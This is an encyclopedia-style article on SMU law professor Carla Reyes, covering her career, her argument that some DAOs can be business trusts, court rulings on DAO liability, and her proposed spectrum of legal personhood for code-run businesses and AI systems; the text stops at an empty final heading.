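# Carla Reyes: Legal Scholar of Blockchain, Businesses Run by Code, and Business Law

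## Career, teaching and the legal ideas behind her work

Carla L. Reyes is a professor of law at Southern Methodist University's Dedman School of Law in Dallas, Texas. She writes on business and commercial law, especially on organizations that keep their money and decision rules in computer programs, often without a conventional board or manager. In most of this work, she asks which existing legal categories fit an organization run by code. It may be a partnership, a trust, a company or nothing the law recognizes, and its classification determines who owns its property, whom a creditor can sue and who pays when the money runs out.

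### Education and legal practice

Reyes graduated first in her class from Whitworth University in 2004 with a bachelor's degree in political science. She spent the following year in San Salvador as a Fulbright scholar, studying the root causes of child trafficking in El Salvador. According to her September 2024 curriculum vitae, SMU's *Carla L. Reyes*, she also ran a workshop that taught law enforcement officials to map trafficking routes with software, and she won a grant for Save the Children to open a shelter for rescued children.

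In 2009, Duke University awarded Reyes a law degree, a master of laws in international and comparative law, and a master of public policy. The Seattle law firm Perkins Coie had hired her as an associate but deferred her start. She spent a year from October 2009 on a fellowship from the firm, representing unaccompanied immigrant children in deportation proceedings. Her first law review article, published in 2011, was still about international law, covering the European Union's privacy directive and the rules of the World Trade Organization.

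Reyes came to her later subject, blockchain, while practicing law at Perkins Coie. She worked there from October 2010 to July 2016, in a group that handled technology deals and privacy, and became the first full-time associate in the firm's blockchain group. A blockchain is a shared transaction record kept by many computers that agree on its contents under common software rules, with no central record keeper. When someone pays in bitcoin, the best-known digital currency, the payer announces the transfer to the network, and the computers check that the payer controls the coins and has not already spent them. A valid transfer goes into the next batch of entries, called a block, which the computers add to their copies of the record. Each block also contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so a change to an old entry would show in every later block.

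The law scholars Primavera De Filippi and Aaron Wright emphasize the permanence of blockchain ledgers in their book *Blockchain and the Law*, as Fortune (2018) noted in a review. A reviewer at the Cato Institute complained that they had passed over the technology's commercial history, since public companies use blockchains for much besides currency. The lack of a record keeper is awkward for lawyers. A court can order a bank to freeze an account or a land registry to correct a title, but on a blockchain there may be nobody to receive the order.

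Many blockchains also run smart contracts, which are programs that change the blockchain's record, for example by moving assets, when set conditions are met. One might hold a buyer's deposit and release it to the seller once a courier confirms delivery. The name is misleading because a smart contract need not be a legal contract. It may carry out a single clause of a longer written agreement, or do something nobody agreed to. Reyes wrote two white papers for Perkins Coie on the legal side of smart contracts, in 2017 with J. Dax Hansen and in 2018 with Hansen and Laurie Rosini. She had left the firm to teach by then but still took on occasional projects for it. Her article *A Unified Theory of Code-Connected Contracts* (2021) proposed a single scale for every agreement that relies on code, based on how complex a change the code makes to the state of the record. A one-off payment would sit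 low on the scale, and a program that keeps recalculating the shares of many investors would sit much higher.

### Stetson and the choice of business entity

Reyes began teaching in July 2016 as a visiting assistant professor at Stetson University College of Law in Florida, where she stayed for two years. She taught Secured Transactions, Business Entities and a drafting class on technology deals. Stetson University's *Visiting Professor Carla Reyes joins Harvard center focused on using digital technologies* (2017) describes how she built the drafting class around an imaginary bitcoin company so that students would encounter the problems of a technology start-up while learning to write its contracts.

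A business entity is the legal form in which people carry on a business, such as a partnership, a corporation or a limited liability company. The choice of entity affects who bears the loss when a business cannot pay its debts. Suppose two friends buy a coffee van and split the profits without signing anything. The law treats them as a general partnership, the default form when two or more persons run a business for profit as co-owners. The business fails owing its supplier $40,000, and its cash and the sale of the van cover only $15,000. The supplier can pursue the friends' personal savings for the other $25,000, and can collect all of it from one friend if the other is broke. If the friends had formed a limited liability company before ordering the coffee, and had given no personal guarantee, the supplier could ordinarily collect only the $15,000. Under this rule, called limited liability,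 owners can lose what they put into a business but do not owe its debts personally.

The company in this example also has legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. It can own the van, sign the supply contract, and sue or be sued in its own name. Legal personhood often comes with limited liability, but not always. In most US states, a general partnership can also own property and defend a lawsuit in its own name, yet its partners are still personally liable for its debts.

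The default rule that applied to the two friends with the coffee van could also apply to a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, which keeps its assets and decision rules in smart contracts. Its members typically hold digital tokens that carry votes. When someone proposes a payment, the token holders vote, and the program releases the money if the proposal clears a threshold set in the code. The founders may never have chosen a legal entity. If a court then decides that the members are co-owners of a business run for profit, thousands of strangers could each be liable for everything the organization owes.

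Reyes was working on this problem at Stetson and presented on it at a business law conference in Utah in June 2017. The resulting article, *If Rockefeller Were a Coder* (2019), argues that some of these organizations can be business trusts. It won the 2018 paper competition of the Southeastern Association of Law Schools.

Reyes also studied how code could implement law. In *Conceptualizing Cryptolaw* (2017), she described "crypto-legal structures", meaning laws, on any subject, that smart contracts implement and deliver. For instance, a legislature might pass a filing rule and have a program apply it without a clerk. She suggested that this could make law more precise and efficient, and that the openness of the code could help expose systemic bias. The article presents these benefits as a possibility to investigate. The main difficulty is that a program applies a mistaken rule as consistently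 as a sound one. Reyes does not treat code as a replacement for law. Her recent paper with Andrea Tosato of SMU and the lawyer Andrew Hinkes is titled *Code is NOT Law* and is forthcoming in the Florida State University Law Review, according to SMU's *Professor Andrea Tosato named Homer R. Mitchell Endowed Professor*.

### Michigan State

In July 2018 Reyes moved to Michigan State University College of Law as an assistant professor and director of its Center for Law, Technology & Innovation. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, an internet research center where she was a faculty associate from 2017 to 2019, called her director of "Legal RnD - the Center for Legal Services Innovation", a name that better reflects the Michigan State center's original focus on access to legal help. In Dennis Kennedy's *MSU Law's Center for Law, Technology & Innovation Under New Interim Leadership* (2020), the college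 described the center's mission as finding ways to bring the law to everyone through the work of students and academics.

Reyes developed the center's courses on law and technology. She and Tulane Law School also set up a twice-yearly roundtable where scholars of business law and technology could get feedback on unfinished papers. *Digging into Algorithms* (2020), an article she wrote with Jeff Ward of Duke, also deals with access to law, along with legal ethics.

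Her second project there was the Michigan State University Blockchain Laboratory, which she co-founded and directed from May 2019. It brought together the law college, the university's business school and its undergraduate entrepreneurship program. In her first year at the university, she raised money for a research center open to all disciplines and designed a shared space for teaching and work. The problems she studies require several disciplines, since someone has to read the computer program before anyone can say what the organization is. But she directed the laboratory for only fourteen months before leaving for Dallas, which is little time for a new research center to produce much.

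### SMU

Reyes joined SMU as an assistant professor in July 2020 and became an associate professor with tenure in June 2023. She most likely became a full professor between January 2025 and April 2026. SMU's *Associate Professor Carla Reyes Honored by AALS* (2025), about an award she received that January, uses the title "associate professor", as does an undated notice, SMU's *Professor Carla L. Reyes Appointed to CFTC Innovation Advisory Committee*. By April 2026, she was "professor" in a list of faculty honors, SMU (2026), that gave two other SMU faculty members the title of associate professor. Her faculty profile, SMU's *Carla L. Reyes*, now has the heading "Professor of Law", though its first sentence still has "Associate Professor".

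At SMU she has taught four main courses. Business Enterprises, which many law schools call Business Associations, covers the choice the coffee van's owners failed to make, and what owners and managers owe one another afterwards. Secured Transactions covers loans in which the lender takes rights in the borrower's property, such as equipment or stock, and can seize it ahead of other creditors if the borrower does not pay. The subject extends to blockchains because a lender who accepts bitcoin as security has to know what counts as taking hold of it. Reyes later advised on that question when the drafters of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model code of US commercial law, revised it for digital assets. The other two courses are Artificial Intelligence & the Law and Blockchain Law & Policy, both of which she had already taught at Michigan State. SMU's current profile of her lists all of these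 courses except Business Enterprises.

Outside bodies have honored her teaching and service more often than any single piece of scholarship. The American Bar Association's technology center named her one of its 20 Women of Legal Tech for 2020, from more than 200 nominees. She won the American Legal Technology Award for Education in 2023. That December, the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors that drafts model codes and summaries of the law, elected her a member. The Association of American Law Schools gave her a 2025 award for mentoring colleagues through changes in technology. She has also chaired the Texas Work Group on Blockchain Matters. The prize for the 2019 trust article is the clearest exception, because a faculty committee chose it from a group of papers in several rounds of voting.

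### Teaching and research by building things

Reyes likes to have students make what they are studying, and she sometimes does so herself. She wrote the casebook *Business Organizations: An Experiential Approach* with Carliss Chatman, a fellow law professor. The 2022 edition runs to 1,056 pages (Carolina Academic Press, *Carla Reyes*). In American legal education, "experiential" means that students practice lawyers' tasks, such as drafting and negotiating, as well as reading court decisions. The bitcoin company at Stetson was an early version of the same idea. At SMU she has coached teams in negotiation and deal-making contests, and one of her teams won the seller's side of a national competition at Baylor Law School in 2021.

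In a project titled *Cryptocurrency as Pedagogy*, Reyes set out to create a digital currency for use in class, so that students would learn the law and the technology together by using it. A student who held a coin could try to pledge it for a loan, or argue over who owes what when a transfer goes wrong. A teaching fellowship at Michigan State and a grant from SMU's center on law, science and technology supported the project. In September 2024 Reyes still counted the article about it as work in progress, so it is better evidence of how she thinks students learn than of whether the method works.

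For *Creating Cryptolaw for the Uniform Commercial Code* (2021), Reyes built a smart contract that serves as a financing statement, the public notice by which a lender announces its claim on a borrower's property. She wrote it in Lexon, a programming language that people without training in code can read. The project tried the general idea of *Conceptualizing Cryptolaw* on one form in one filing system, where a reader can see what the program does and what it leaves to the law. An unfinished companion, *Computable LLCs for Regular People*, applies the approach to a small limited liability company whose operating agreement, the contract among its owners, is a readable program.

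Readable code matters to her partly because she thinks lawyers and engineers misunderstand each other. In a series of articles called *Emerging Technology's Language Wars*, she looks for where this happens using corpus linguistics, the study of how words are used across large collections of text. The 2023 article on cryptocurrency measures how far regulation has diverged from the way the technology works. She also devoted an essay to the term "smart contract", which is likely to cause such confusion.

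Three other books by Reyes have been listed as forthcoming, but none appears to have been published, which leaves the 2022 casebook as her only book in print. In September 2020 Emory Law (2020) announced that two of them would come out in 2021. One was a Cambridge University Press handbook on artificial intelligence and law with Kristin Johnson, then at Emory, and the other was a casebook on the same subject with Johnson and Jeff Ward. In August 2025 Johnson's publication list, GW Law's *Johnson, Kristin* (2025), still listed both as forthcoming, with Aspen as the casebook's publisher and no mention of Ward. The third book is a blockchain law casebook for West Academic with Del Wright of Louisiana State University. Wright's biography, ExpertFile's *Del Wright*, still described it as "in the works" in late 2025. As of June 2026 SMU's profile still listed the handbook and the blockchain casebook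 as "forthcoming 2024".

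## The business trust as a legal form for organizations run by code

The DAO was an investment fund that launched in 2016 on Ethereum, a blockchain built to run smart contracts. Investors sent it ether, Ethereum's currency, and received tokens that gave them a vote on which start-ups to back and a share of any profit. They had put in $168 million when, on June 17, 2016, a token holder exploited a flaw in the code and siphoned off $55 million. The fund had not yet made any investments. Ethereum's programmers dealt with the loss by restructuring the code, and no court decided who should have paid for it.

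Reyes (2019) took up that question in *If Rockefeller Were a Coder*. She considered The DAO a classic accidental partnership, like the one between the coffee van's owners, because its investors had pooled their money, voted on its use and agreed how to split the gains. In 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) called The DAO an unincorporated organization, which she thought might also be read to mean a partnership. She argued that the founders of later organizations could set them up as business trusts to protect investors from personal liability, but did not claim that The DAO had been one.

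### Why the usual forms fit badly

Although partnership suited The DAO, Reyes worries that the same default could make partners of people who never thought they were in business together. One of her examples is bitcoin. Miners, who run the computers that add new blocks, earn coins and fees, and holders gain when bitcoin's price rises. If a court saw both groups as co-owners of the network, someone who bought bitcoin to pay for things could be liable for losses when the network's software splits into rival versions. So could Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator who released the code for anyone to use. She thinks this would harm consumers and discourage people from writing open-source software. The example is a stretch, because co-owners of a business normally share in managing it and an ordinary bitcoin holder manages nothing. A DAO token holder who can vote is much closer to being a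 partner.

She also considers smart contracts that sell a company's tokens to the public. Companies raised about $21.5 billion through 1,072 of these sales in 2018. A company that sets up the smart contract alone has no partner, and a court that counted the buyers as partners would expose to liability the consumers regulators were trying to protect.

A corporation would give the owners limited liability, but corporate statutes generally require human directors, and a corporation must have at least one shareholder that the law recognizes as a person. An organization that runs entirely on code has neither. The law professor Lynn LoPucki argues that a Delaware corporation can appoint another entity to manage it instead of having a board. Reyes doubts that founders who are reluctant to register one entity would set up several.

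A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible, since its owners can write most of its rules. Reyes objects to it mainly on practical grounds. Many blockchain developers distrust government and may refuse to file anything with a state. An LLC also does little for a programmer who mainly fears being sued over a coding mistake, because it does not shield people from liability for their own wrongs. These are reasons founders might not form an LLC, but they do not justify taking away creditors' claims when founders skip the paperwork. Her case for another form therefore depends on the harm that partnership would do.

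### From Standard Oil certificates to tokens

John D. Rockefeller had a similar problem when he tried to combine oil refiners across several states. Corporation statutes then commonly capped a company's capital, limited its life to 25 years and restricted its business in other states. In 1882 he introduced the Standard Oil Trust, a business trust, as his solution. A business trust is a business created by agreement, in which trustees hold and manage property for the profit of people who hold transferable certificates.

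The refiners first moved their assets into a separate Standard Oil company in each state. The shareholders of those companies then exchanged their stock for trust certificates, at one certificate for every $100 of stock. They elected nine trustees, who controlled all the companies by holding their stock. The companies paid their dividends to the trust, and the trustees passed the money on to the certificate holders in proportion to their holdings.

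Business trusts are still common among mutual funds and real estate investment trusts. Many states give the certificate holders limited liability and let the trust sue and be sued in its own name. In some states, including North Carolina and Utah, the founders do not have to file anything with the government, which makes the trust attractive to people who are unwilling to register a company.

Reyes proposes two kinds of token to fit a DAO into this form. Investors pay in ether and receive certificate tokens, which entitle them to a share of the profits. Holders of these tokens can vote only on who the trustees are and whether to change the basic structure of the code. The trustees hold trustee tokens, which carry no share of the profits but let them choose products, hire contractors and pay out earnings. Moving the organization's property requires a trustee token.

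A real DAO would probably need to be redesigned to qualify as a business trust. Reyes discusses SuperDAO, a project that appeared after The DAO failed. Its main token holders could both direct the enterprise and share in its profits, as partners do. To turn it into a trust, she would limit those holders to the two votes of a certificate holder and give control of the business to elected trustees, who would hold a new token.

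### The Plantoid and software as trustee

In one of Reyes's examples, the trustee is a program made up of Ethereum smart contracts. It operates a Plantoid, a metal sculpture of a plant. Passersby can send the sculpture cryptocurrency, and it responds with a mechanical dance or a light show. Once it has collected enough money, the program invites artists to propose a new Plantoid. The people who sent money vote on the proposals, and the winning artist receives the funds, plus a small share of what the new sculpture later collects.

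A court might call the artists partners because they share in the income of a continuing enterprise, and Reyes thinks the prospect of unlimited liability would deter them. In her version, the smart contracts are the trustee and hold the Plantoid's money. The artists are the certificate holders and contribute work instead of cash. They have no say in which proposal wins, so they look more like passive investors than the token holders of an ordinary DAO do.

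| Role | Standard Oil Trust | DAO with two kinds of token | Plantoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Stock in the state companies | Ether from investors | Cryptocurrency from admirers |
| Trustee | Nine people | Holders of trustee tokens | The smart contracts |
| Certificate holders | Former stockholders | Holders of certificate tokens | The artists |
| Who picks the trustee | Certificate holders | Holders of certificate tokens | No one; the role is built into the design |

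The Plantoid is also the hardest case for the theory. A trustee must be able to hold title to property, and a program cannot legally own anything unless the law already treats it as a person. Reyes expects personhood to come from forming the trust, but forming the trust seems to require a trustee who is already a legal person. Trustees also owe certificate holders the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and it is hard to see how a program could owe that care or pay damages for failing to provide it. In a short online post about the paper, Reyes listed such duties among the key questions that decentralized businesses would raise. A human trustee who promised to follow the program would avoid both problems, but the Plantoid would then no longer run itself.

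### What a token holder could owe

Suppose a DAO has $2 million in assets and owes outside creditors $10 million. It has 1,000 token holders, who each paid $5,000. The creditors take the $2 million first, which leaves $8 million unpaid.

If the DAO is a general partnership, every holder loses the $5,000 and is also liable for the debt. Partners are jointly and severally liable, so a creditor can demand the full $8 million from any one of them, not just an equal share of $8,000. That person could ask the other 999 to contribute, but might be unable to identify them.

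If the DAO is a valid business trust in a state that gives certificate holders limited liability, each holder loses the $5,000 and owes nothing more. The creditors bear the $8 million loss, unless they have a claim against someone, such as a careless programmer, for that person's own conduct.

Holders keep this protection only if the trustees have full control of the business and the holders have no control over the trustees. Reyes takes this rule from *Schumann-Heink v. Folsom*, a 1927 case in which the Illinois Supreme Court treated holders as partners if they kept control over the trustees and had authority to manage the business. If the 1,000 holders in the illustration could order the trustees to make or stop payments, each could again owe the whole $8 million.

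Her own design falls between those two descriptions. Holders of certificate tokens cannot run the business, but they elect the trustees and can vote to change the code. Other authorities she cites treat the power to elect and remove trustees as a normal part of a business trust, and Standard Oil's certificate holders elected theirs. A court that took the Illinois wording literally could still find that her token holders had too much control. The founders could let the trustees choose their own successors, but the investors would then have no way to remove a bad trustee.

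### Unsettled points and Bayern's LLC

Reyes concedes that it is unclear what would count as the trust instrument, the agreement that creates the trust. It might be the code, the white paper that describes the project, or the first block of the blockchain. She proposes an ordinary written contract that investors accept when they buy tokens and that the code carries out. This works for new projects, but Bitcoin had no such contract at its launch, and she says only that it "could have been" formed as a trust.

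Tokens with a practical use are a harder case. People hold ether partly as an investment, but they also spend it to run programs on Ethereum. Reyes asks whether a holder who spends it is taking part in the business and so becomes a partner. If so, every holder might lose limited liability, or only those who used their tokens. She leaves the question open. A DAO's founders could reduce the risk by using separate tokens for ownership and spending.

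She also leaves open which state's law would apply. The holders and trustees may live anywhere, and states differ on business trusts. The founders could name a state in the trust instrument, but that might not bind a creditor who never agreed to it. This is the most serious of the three difficulties with her proposal, because limited liability is of little use to investors who cannot tell in advance whether a court will recognize it.

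A method from the law professor Shawn Bayern avoids much of this uncertainty. A person registers an LLC and writes an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a program decides. In one version, the founder then withdraws, leaving a company with no human members. LLCs can already make contracts and own property, so the software can do both through the company. The company has a written agreement and a home state, and a statute gives its members limited liability.

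Some critics expect courts to block the method, either because it departs too far from legal experience or because judges will fear giving power to machines. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) replied that these critics underestimate how hard it is to challenge a company that complies with the statute, and that the method probably needs to succeed in only one jurisdiction. The LLC offers more legal certainty to founders who are willing to file a form. The trust is mainly useful to founders who won't file one, and they still need a written agreement and a token designed around it.

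### What courts have said about DAOs

US courts have mostly discussed DAOs as partnerships or unincorporated associations. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO for running an unregistered trading platform. The agency described the DAO as an association of the token holders who had voted on how to run it. The agency won by default in June 2023 because nobody appeared for the DAO, so no defendant disputed that description in court.

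Users also sued privately over losses from a hack of the same project, then called bZx. In March 2023 a federal court in southern California refused to dismiss the case. The judge found that the users had alleged enough to suggest that the token holders were a general partnership running lending and trading products for profit. At that stage a judge assumes that the users' factual claims are true, so the ruling did not establish that any token holder owed money.

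In *The Contractarian Joint Venture*, Reyes and Hurt (2025) write that at least three courts have "held" that the participants in a DAO formed a partnership. That overstates the rulings they describe. One of the three cases is bZx. In another, a Texas federal court called Tornado Cash, a privacy program for Ethereum, an association of its founders, its developers and its DAO. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2024 without deciding whether any such entity existed. In the third, over a project called PoolTogether, the court only hinted at a partnership. Reyes and Hurt also cite a 2024 ruling on Lido DAO, and they say the court assumed that the DAO was a general partnership and that its tokens were securities. These cases give token holders good reason to worry, but no court in them has ruled after a trial that a holder must pay a DAO's debts.

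The business trust has even less support from the courts. Reyes and Hurt name no US court that has accepted it as a DAO's legal form. Their example of a trust in use, the Dash DAO Irrevocable Trust, is in New Zealand, so it offers little guidance on how an American judge would treat the token holders.

### The contractarian joint venture

Reyes had already begun to consider alternatives to the trust. In *(Un)Corporate Crypto-Governance* (2020), she urged blockchain communities to borrow governance models from corporate law, because courts would respect them and communities could still adapt them. The 2025 article, which she wrote with Christine Hurt, an SMU colleague who works on partnership and securities law, deals with a problem that the trust makes worse.

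Under a Supreme Court test from 1946, an investment is usually a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. The issuer must then register it and make costly disclosures, unless an exemption applies. Certificate holders who leave everything to the trustees fit that description closely. Reyes noted in 2019 that federal law might treat trust certificates as securities, and asked who the issuer would be if a program were the only trustee. Giving token holders real control can make the tokens less likely to be securities, but it also makes the holders look more like partners.

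Reyes and Hurt look for a solution in a 2021 Delaware ruling, *Symbiont.io v. Ipreo Holdings*. Two companies had formed a joint venture, a shared business project, but agreed that it was not a partnership. Courts usually apply partnership law to joint ventures anyway, but the Delaware court applied the contract and accepted that the companies had waived the duties of loyalty that partners normally owe each other. A DAO could adopt a similar contract without a state filing or a public list of members. If its members shared control in practice, their tokens would be less likely to count as securities.

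However, a contract among the members cannot give them limited liability against outsiders. In the $10 million illustration, the creditors could still pursue any holder for the missing $8 million. Reyes and Hurt suggest that members waive their claims against one another, which helps only if the people who lose money are members. They also suggest that each member hold tokens through a separate company, so that a creditor could ordinarily reach only that company's assets, but a thousand holders would then need a thousand companies. The ruling is weak support for a DAO because it settled a dispute between two sophisticated businesses and involved no outside creditor.

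Changes in membership are also difficult for a joint venture, because every member has to agree to its contract. Reyes and Hurt say it is unclear how the agreement could pass to someone who buys a token from an earlier holder. A business trust handles this better because its certificates are transferable from the start.

The article's less novel suggestion, a limited liability partnership, looks more useful. This is a general partnership that files a form to give its partners limited liability. In Delaware the form must state the number of partners but not their names, and the partners can still share control. In the illustration, a holder would lose the $5,000 and owe nothing more. Some states reserve these partnerships for licensed professionals, and a few may treat interests in them as securities, so the founders would have to choose their state carefully.

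In the 2025 article, Reyes changes her practical advice but does not withdraw her 2019 argument that some DAOs can be business trusts. She and Hurt still describe the trust as offering limited liability, but say it may not suit DAOs in practice. They explain that much of the securities enforcement came after 2019, as did the Corporate Transparency Act, a federal law requiring many companies to report their owners. The enforcement is a strong reason to reconsider, but the Act is a weaker one because, as they acknowledge, it probably would not cover a trust formed purely by contract, and a March 2025 interim rule exempted companies formed in the United States.

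Reyes and Hurt also think many DAOs should not need a special legal form. They propose adding a line to the model partnership statute that most states follow. Under it, dispersed members who coordinate through digital records would not count as partners if the only revenue came from individuals selling, investing or reusing their own records. This would protect people who vote on updates to open-source software, but not members of a fund that raised money from token holders to increase the tokens' value. A fund like The DAO could therefore still be a partnership.

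## Legal personhood for businesses run by software

The choice between a partnership, a trust and a company decides who pays the debts of a business run by code, but not what other rights the business should have. A US corporation, for example, can claim some constitutional rights, including free speech. In footnote 24 of her 2019 trust article, Reyes left corporate personhood for a later paper, and she returned to it in two 2021 articles. By then her subject had widened from blockchain ventures to artificial intelligence (AI) and "autonomous businesses", her term for businesses operated entirely through computer code.

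### A corporation with no people

*Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) begins with a story that the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen told in 1986. Rupert Personless and his partners form a corporation to make small widgets. It opens factories and sells shares to the public, and professional managers take over when the founders retire. Then Personless Corporation buys back all its shares, dismisses its employees and hands management to computers.

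Dan-Cohen argued that this would hardly change the corporation's legal position. It could still protect its property and enforce its contracts, and it would still have to honor them. It would also keep giving to local charities and supporting political candidates who favored its business.

The political argument for personhood is harder to apply to Personless Corporation because it has no shareholders. One common reason for protecting a corporation's speech is that its shareholders have a right to speak. Dan-Cohen thought lawyers would understand corporations better if they compared them to intelligent machines instead of persons. Other scholars have called that comparison implausible because it assumes a corporation without people. Reyes thinks blockchains and machine learning, in which programs improve at a task by working through data, have brought such a corporation close to reality.

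### Six kinds of automated business

Before deciding what rights these businesses should have, Reyes (2021) classified them in *Autonomous Business Reality* by two kinds of automation. Operational automation takes over routine work, such as moving goods around a warehouse. Managerial automation takes over some of the running of the business, such as assigning jobs to workers. Together, the two kinds produce six categories in three groups.

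| Group | Category | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Plus | Primarily Operationally Automated | Does routine work under ordinary managers | Amazon, with its warehouse robots |
| Traditional Plus | Managerial Automation Light | Replaces some middle managers, but a board stays in charge | Uber, whose software matches drivers with riders |
| Distributed Business Entities | Autonomous Mediating Hierarchy | Does almost all the work and replaces professional managers, so the owners run the business directly | MakerDAO, which issues the digital currency DAI and keeps its value stable |
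| Distributed Business Entities | Mostly Autonomous | Goes further by doing without owners | The Plantoid |
| Autonomous Entities | Fully Autonomous | Controls all operations and management, while people maintain and update the code | Metronome, which sells its own digital currency |
| Autonomous Entities | Algorithmic Entities | Runs the business with no human involvement after launch | None yet; Personless Corporation would be one if nobody could change its programs |

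Reyes uses Amazon and Uber as a baseline for comparison. They are not autonomous businesses under her definition, because people still run them. Amazon still has shareholders, a board and officers no matter how many robots it buys, so she argues that automation alone does not make a business exceptional. She is more interested in changes to governance, such as owners running a large business without a board. She also thinks conventional companies could make some of the same changes with much simpler technology.

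Reyes uses the taxonomy to explain a dispute between Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki. Bayern saw few drawbacks in letting software act through a limited liability company, while LoPucki warned that companies controlled by algorithms could bring a "risk of existential catastrophe". She thinks Bayern was mostly describing Distributed Business Entities, in which people are still involved, while LoPucki was describing Algorithmic Entities, which nobody can modify.

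She is clearly right about LoPucki, who defined his subject that way. Her description fits Bayern less well, because in a passage she quotes, he wrote that his conclusions covered everything from a network of vending machines to a future robot that could pass for human in conversation. The two professors therefore disagree about more than which businesses to discuss.

### AI systems and the people in them

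The taxonomy describes what the software does in a business, but Reyes also needed a way to describe what people do around the software. She took it from *Digging into Algorithms*, her article with Jeff Ward. Reyes and Ward argued that lawyers misjudge algorithms by considering them apart from any particular use. Lawyers who want to protect the profession overestimate what algorithms can do, while people who want to widen access to legal help overlook some of what they could do.

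Under their definition, an AI system includes the computation itself, as well as its design, the selection of data, the use of its outputs and any audit. When a bank uses a program to approve mortgages, for example, people choose the past loans the program learns from and what it should predict. The bank decides whether a refusal is final or goes to a loan officer, and whether anyone checks the refusals for bias. If the program wrongly turns down an applicant, any of these decisions could be the cause, even though no employee looked at the application.

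This is why Reyes questions the legal literature's focus on AI that acts without human intervention. She calls it surprising, since people shape even complex systems and many successful ones combine human and computer decisions. She would ask which rights and duties a particular system needs in its socio-technical context, rather than whether AI in general should be a legal person. That context includes the people, data, purposes and rules that shape what the system does in use.

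In 2021 Reyes assumed that only narrow AI existed, meaning programs that do well at limited tasks such as chess. AI agents, which work through a task over many steps, can now complete much longer software tasks than AI could then. People still choose an agent's task and decide what to do with the result, so her definition still applies. But they may make far fewer decisions in between, which makes the focus on autonomy more reasonable than it looked in 2021.

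Her argument does not depend on whether software is conscious. In a 2022 post for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Reyes discussed a Google developer who lost his job after leaking information about a chatbot he thought might be sentient. She pointed out that the very passive smart contracts behind most DAOs are nothing like a sentient machine. She connected the two because both raise the possibility of legal personhood for software that people barely supervise.

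### Three purposes of legal personhood

Scholars of AI personhood and scholars of corporate personhood rarely engage with each other's work. Reyes finds the same three purposes in both debates.

One purpose of legal personhood is to protect the rights of natural people. In the nineteenth century, courts protected corporate property partly because taking it would harm the people who had invested in the corporation. In the AI debate, some scholars would give robots limited rights to protect the people who deal with them.

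Another reason to grant legal personhood is to uphold social values. Treating a corporation as a person allows the law to impose duties on it and hold it responsible for harm to others. The robot ethicist Kate Darling has argued for protecting some social robots because people who abuse lifelike machines may become less sensitive to cruelty.

The third purpose is legal convenience. A supplier can sign one contract with a corporation and sue it under one name, without tracking down thousands of shareholders.

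None of the three requires the legal person to think or feel. They can also justify different sets of rights. Convenience may require only the ability to contract and be sued, while protecting a group's members may also require constitutional rights.

### The personhood spectrum

Reyes then matches each group in her taxonomy with theories from both debates, and proposes a different level of personhood for each group.

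Traditional Plus corporations use AI as property, so the technology is no reason to give them more or fewer rights. They keep what Reyes calls Restricted Personhood, the status of ordinary corporations today, which have only the rights that statutes and courts give them. For example, the Supreme Court has protected corporations against unreasonable searches but refused them the right against self-incrimination.

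In Distributed Business Entities, people use the software to act together. Reyes sees these businesses both as associations of people and as entities in their own right. She proposes giving them Full Personhood, with rights and responsibilities closer to a human being's, because people should not lose their individual rights when they make decisions together.

Autonomous Entities would receive Limited Personhood. The public may deal with them as if they were social actors, but they involve few or no people whose rights need protecting. Reyes argues that they exist as legal persons only because a state allows it, and that until the state does so, the software is just property or a tool.

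As automation increases along this spectrum, rights rise from Amazon to MakerDAO, where the owners participate more directly, and then fall sharply at Metronome, where people only maintain the code.

### MakerDAO and Metronome

MakerDAO and Metronome both sell digital currency through code, but they would have very different rights if each became a corporation. Suppose a state banned companies from commenting on a banking bill, and MakerDAO's owners had voted to publish a statement against the bill. Under Full Personhood, MakerDAO could argue that the ban silenced the owners who voted. Metronome has no such group behind its decisions. Its software sets prices through auctions in which the price falls over time, then records each sale.

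If a flaw in Metronome's code cost a customer $50,000, Limited Personhood would let the customer sue Metronome itself and collect from its assets. In the 2022 post, Reyes suggested that an Autonomous Entity might be able to be sued and to contract for insurance, but have no other rights. That is too narrow as stated, because a business that buys insurance has to own the money for the premium and be able to enforce the policy if the insurer refuses to pay.

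Reyes also suggests withholding personhood from an Autonomous Entity that does not do enough to follow the formal requirements of corporate law. The law could then treat the software as its developers' property, and the customer in the example could try to recover the $50,000 from them. She wants this threat to discourage people from using such a business to avoid liability for harm they expect it to cause.

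The case for Full Personhood is weaker. Many critics think corporations already have too many rights, given how little most shareholders have to do with running them. Reyes replies that this objection has less force when the owners make the decisions. She suggests that legislatures could offer more rights to conventional corporations that give their owners more control, though she concedes that this might not survive a legal challenge. She does not list the rights that Full Personhood would add, so it is hard to judge what the public would be giving up.

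The Plantoid, a self-financing sculpture, is also a problem for Reyes's argument. She justifies Full Personhood on the grounds that owners take part in management, yet she says that nobody owns a Plantoid. She groups it with MakerDAO because its software lets people finance and produce art together. As a result, it could have a stronger claim to constitutional rights than Amazon. Her argument would be more convincing if she kept Full Personhood for businesses like MakerDAO, whose owners run them.

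### The case for caution or refusal

Other scholars who have compared AI with corporations are much more skeptical about making it a legal person. In *Artificially Intelligent Persons* (2021), Nadia Banteka reviewed court cases on legal personhood and concluded that they do not support extending it to AI. She urged legislators to use extreme caution, partly because machine learning programs can be unpredictable, opaque and increasingly autonomous. In *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant compared AI with corporations and other nonhuman legal persons and concluded that "the case for electronic personhood is weak".

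Reyes replies that AI systems differ too much for a single verdict on AI personhood. She notes that these scholars also accept that different legal persons can have different rights and duties. She concludes that the law can give a system only the parts of personhood that its use requires, which may be none. She would treat a warehouse robot as property, the same result as refusing personhood to all AI.

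The disagreement matters most for a business like Metronome. Reyes would make the business a defendant so that someone is liable for the harm it does. A lawmaker who rejected that approach could make its developers liable instead. Her approach has an advantage when the developers are hard to identify or did nothing wrong, but it helps an injured customer only if the business has money or insurance. Her definition of an AI system also does not remove Banteka's concern about unpredictability, because people may have chosen all the data and designed the program without being able to foresee what it would do.

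### State laws against AI personhood

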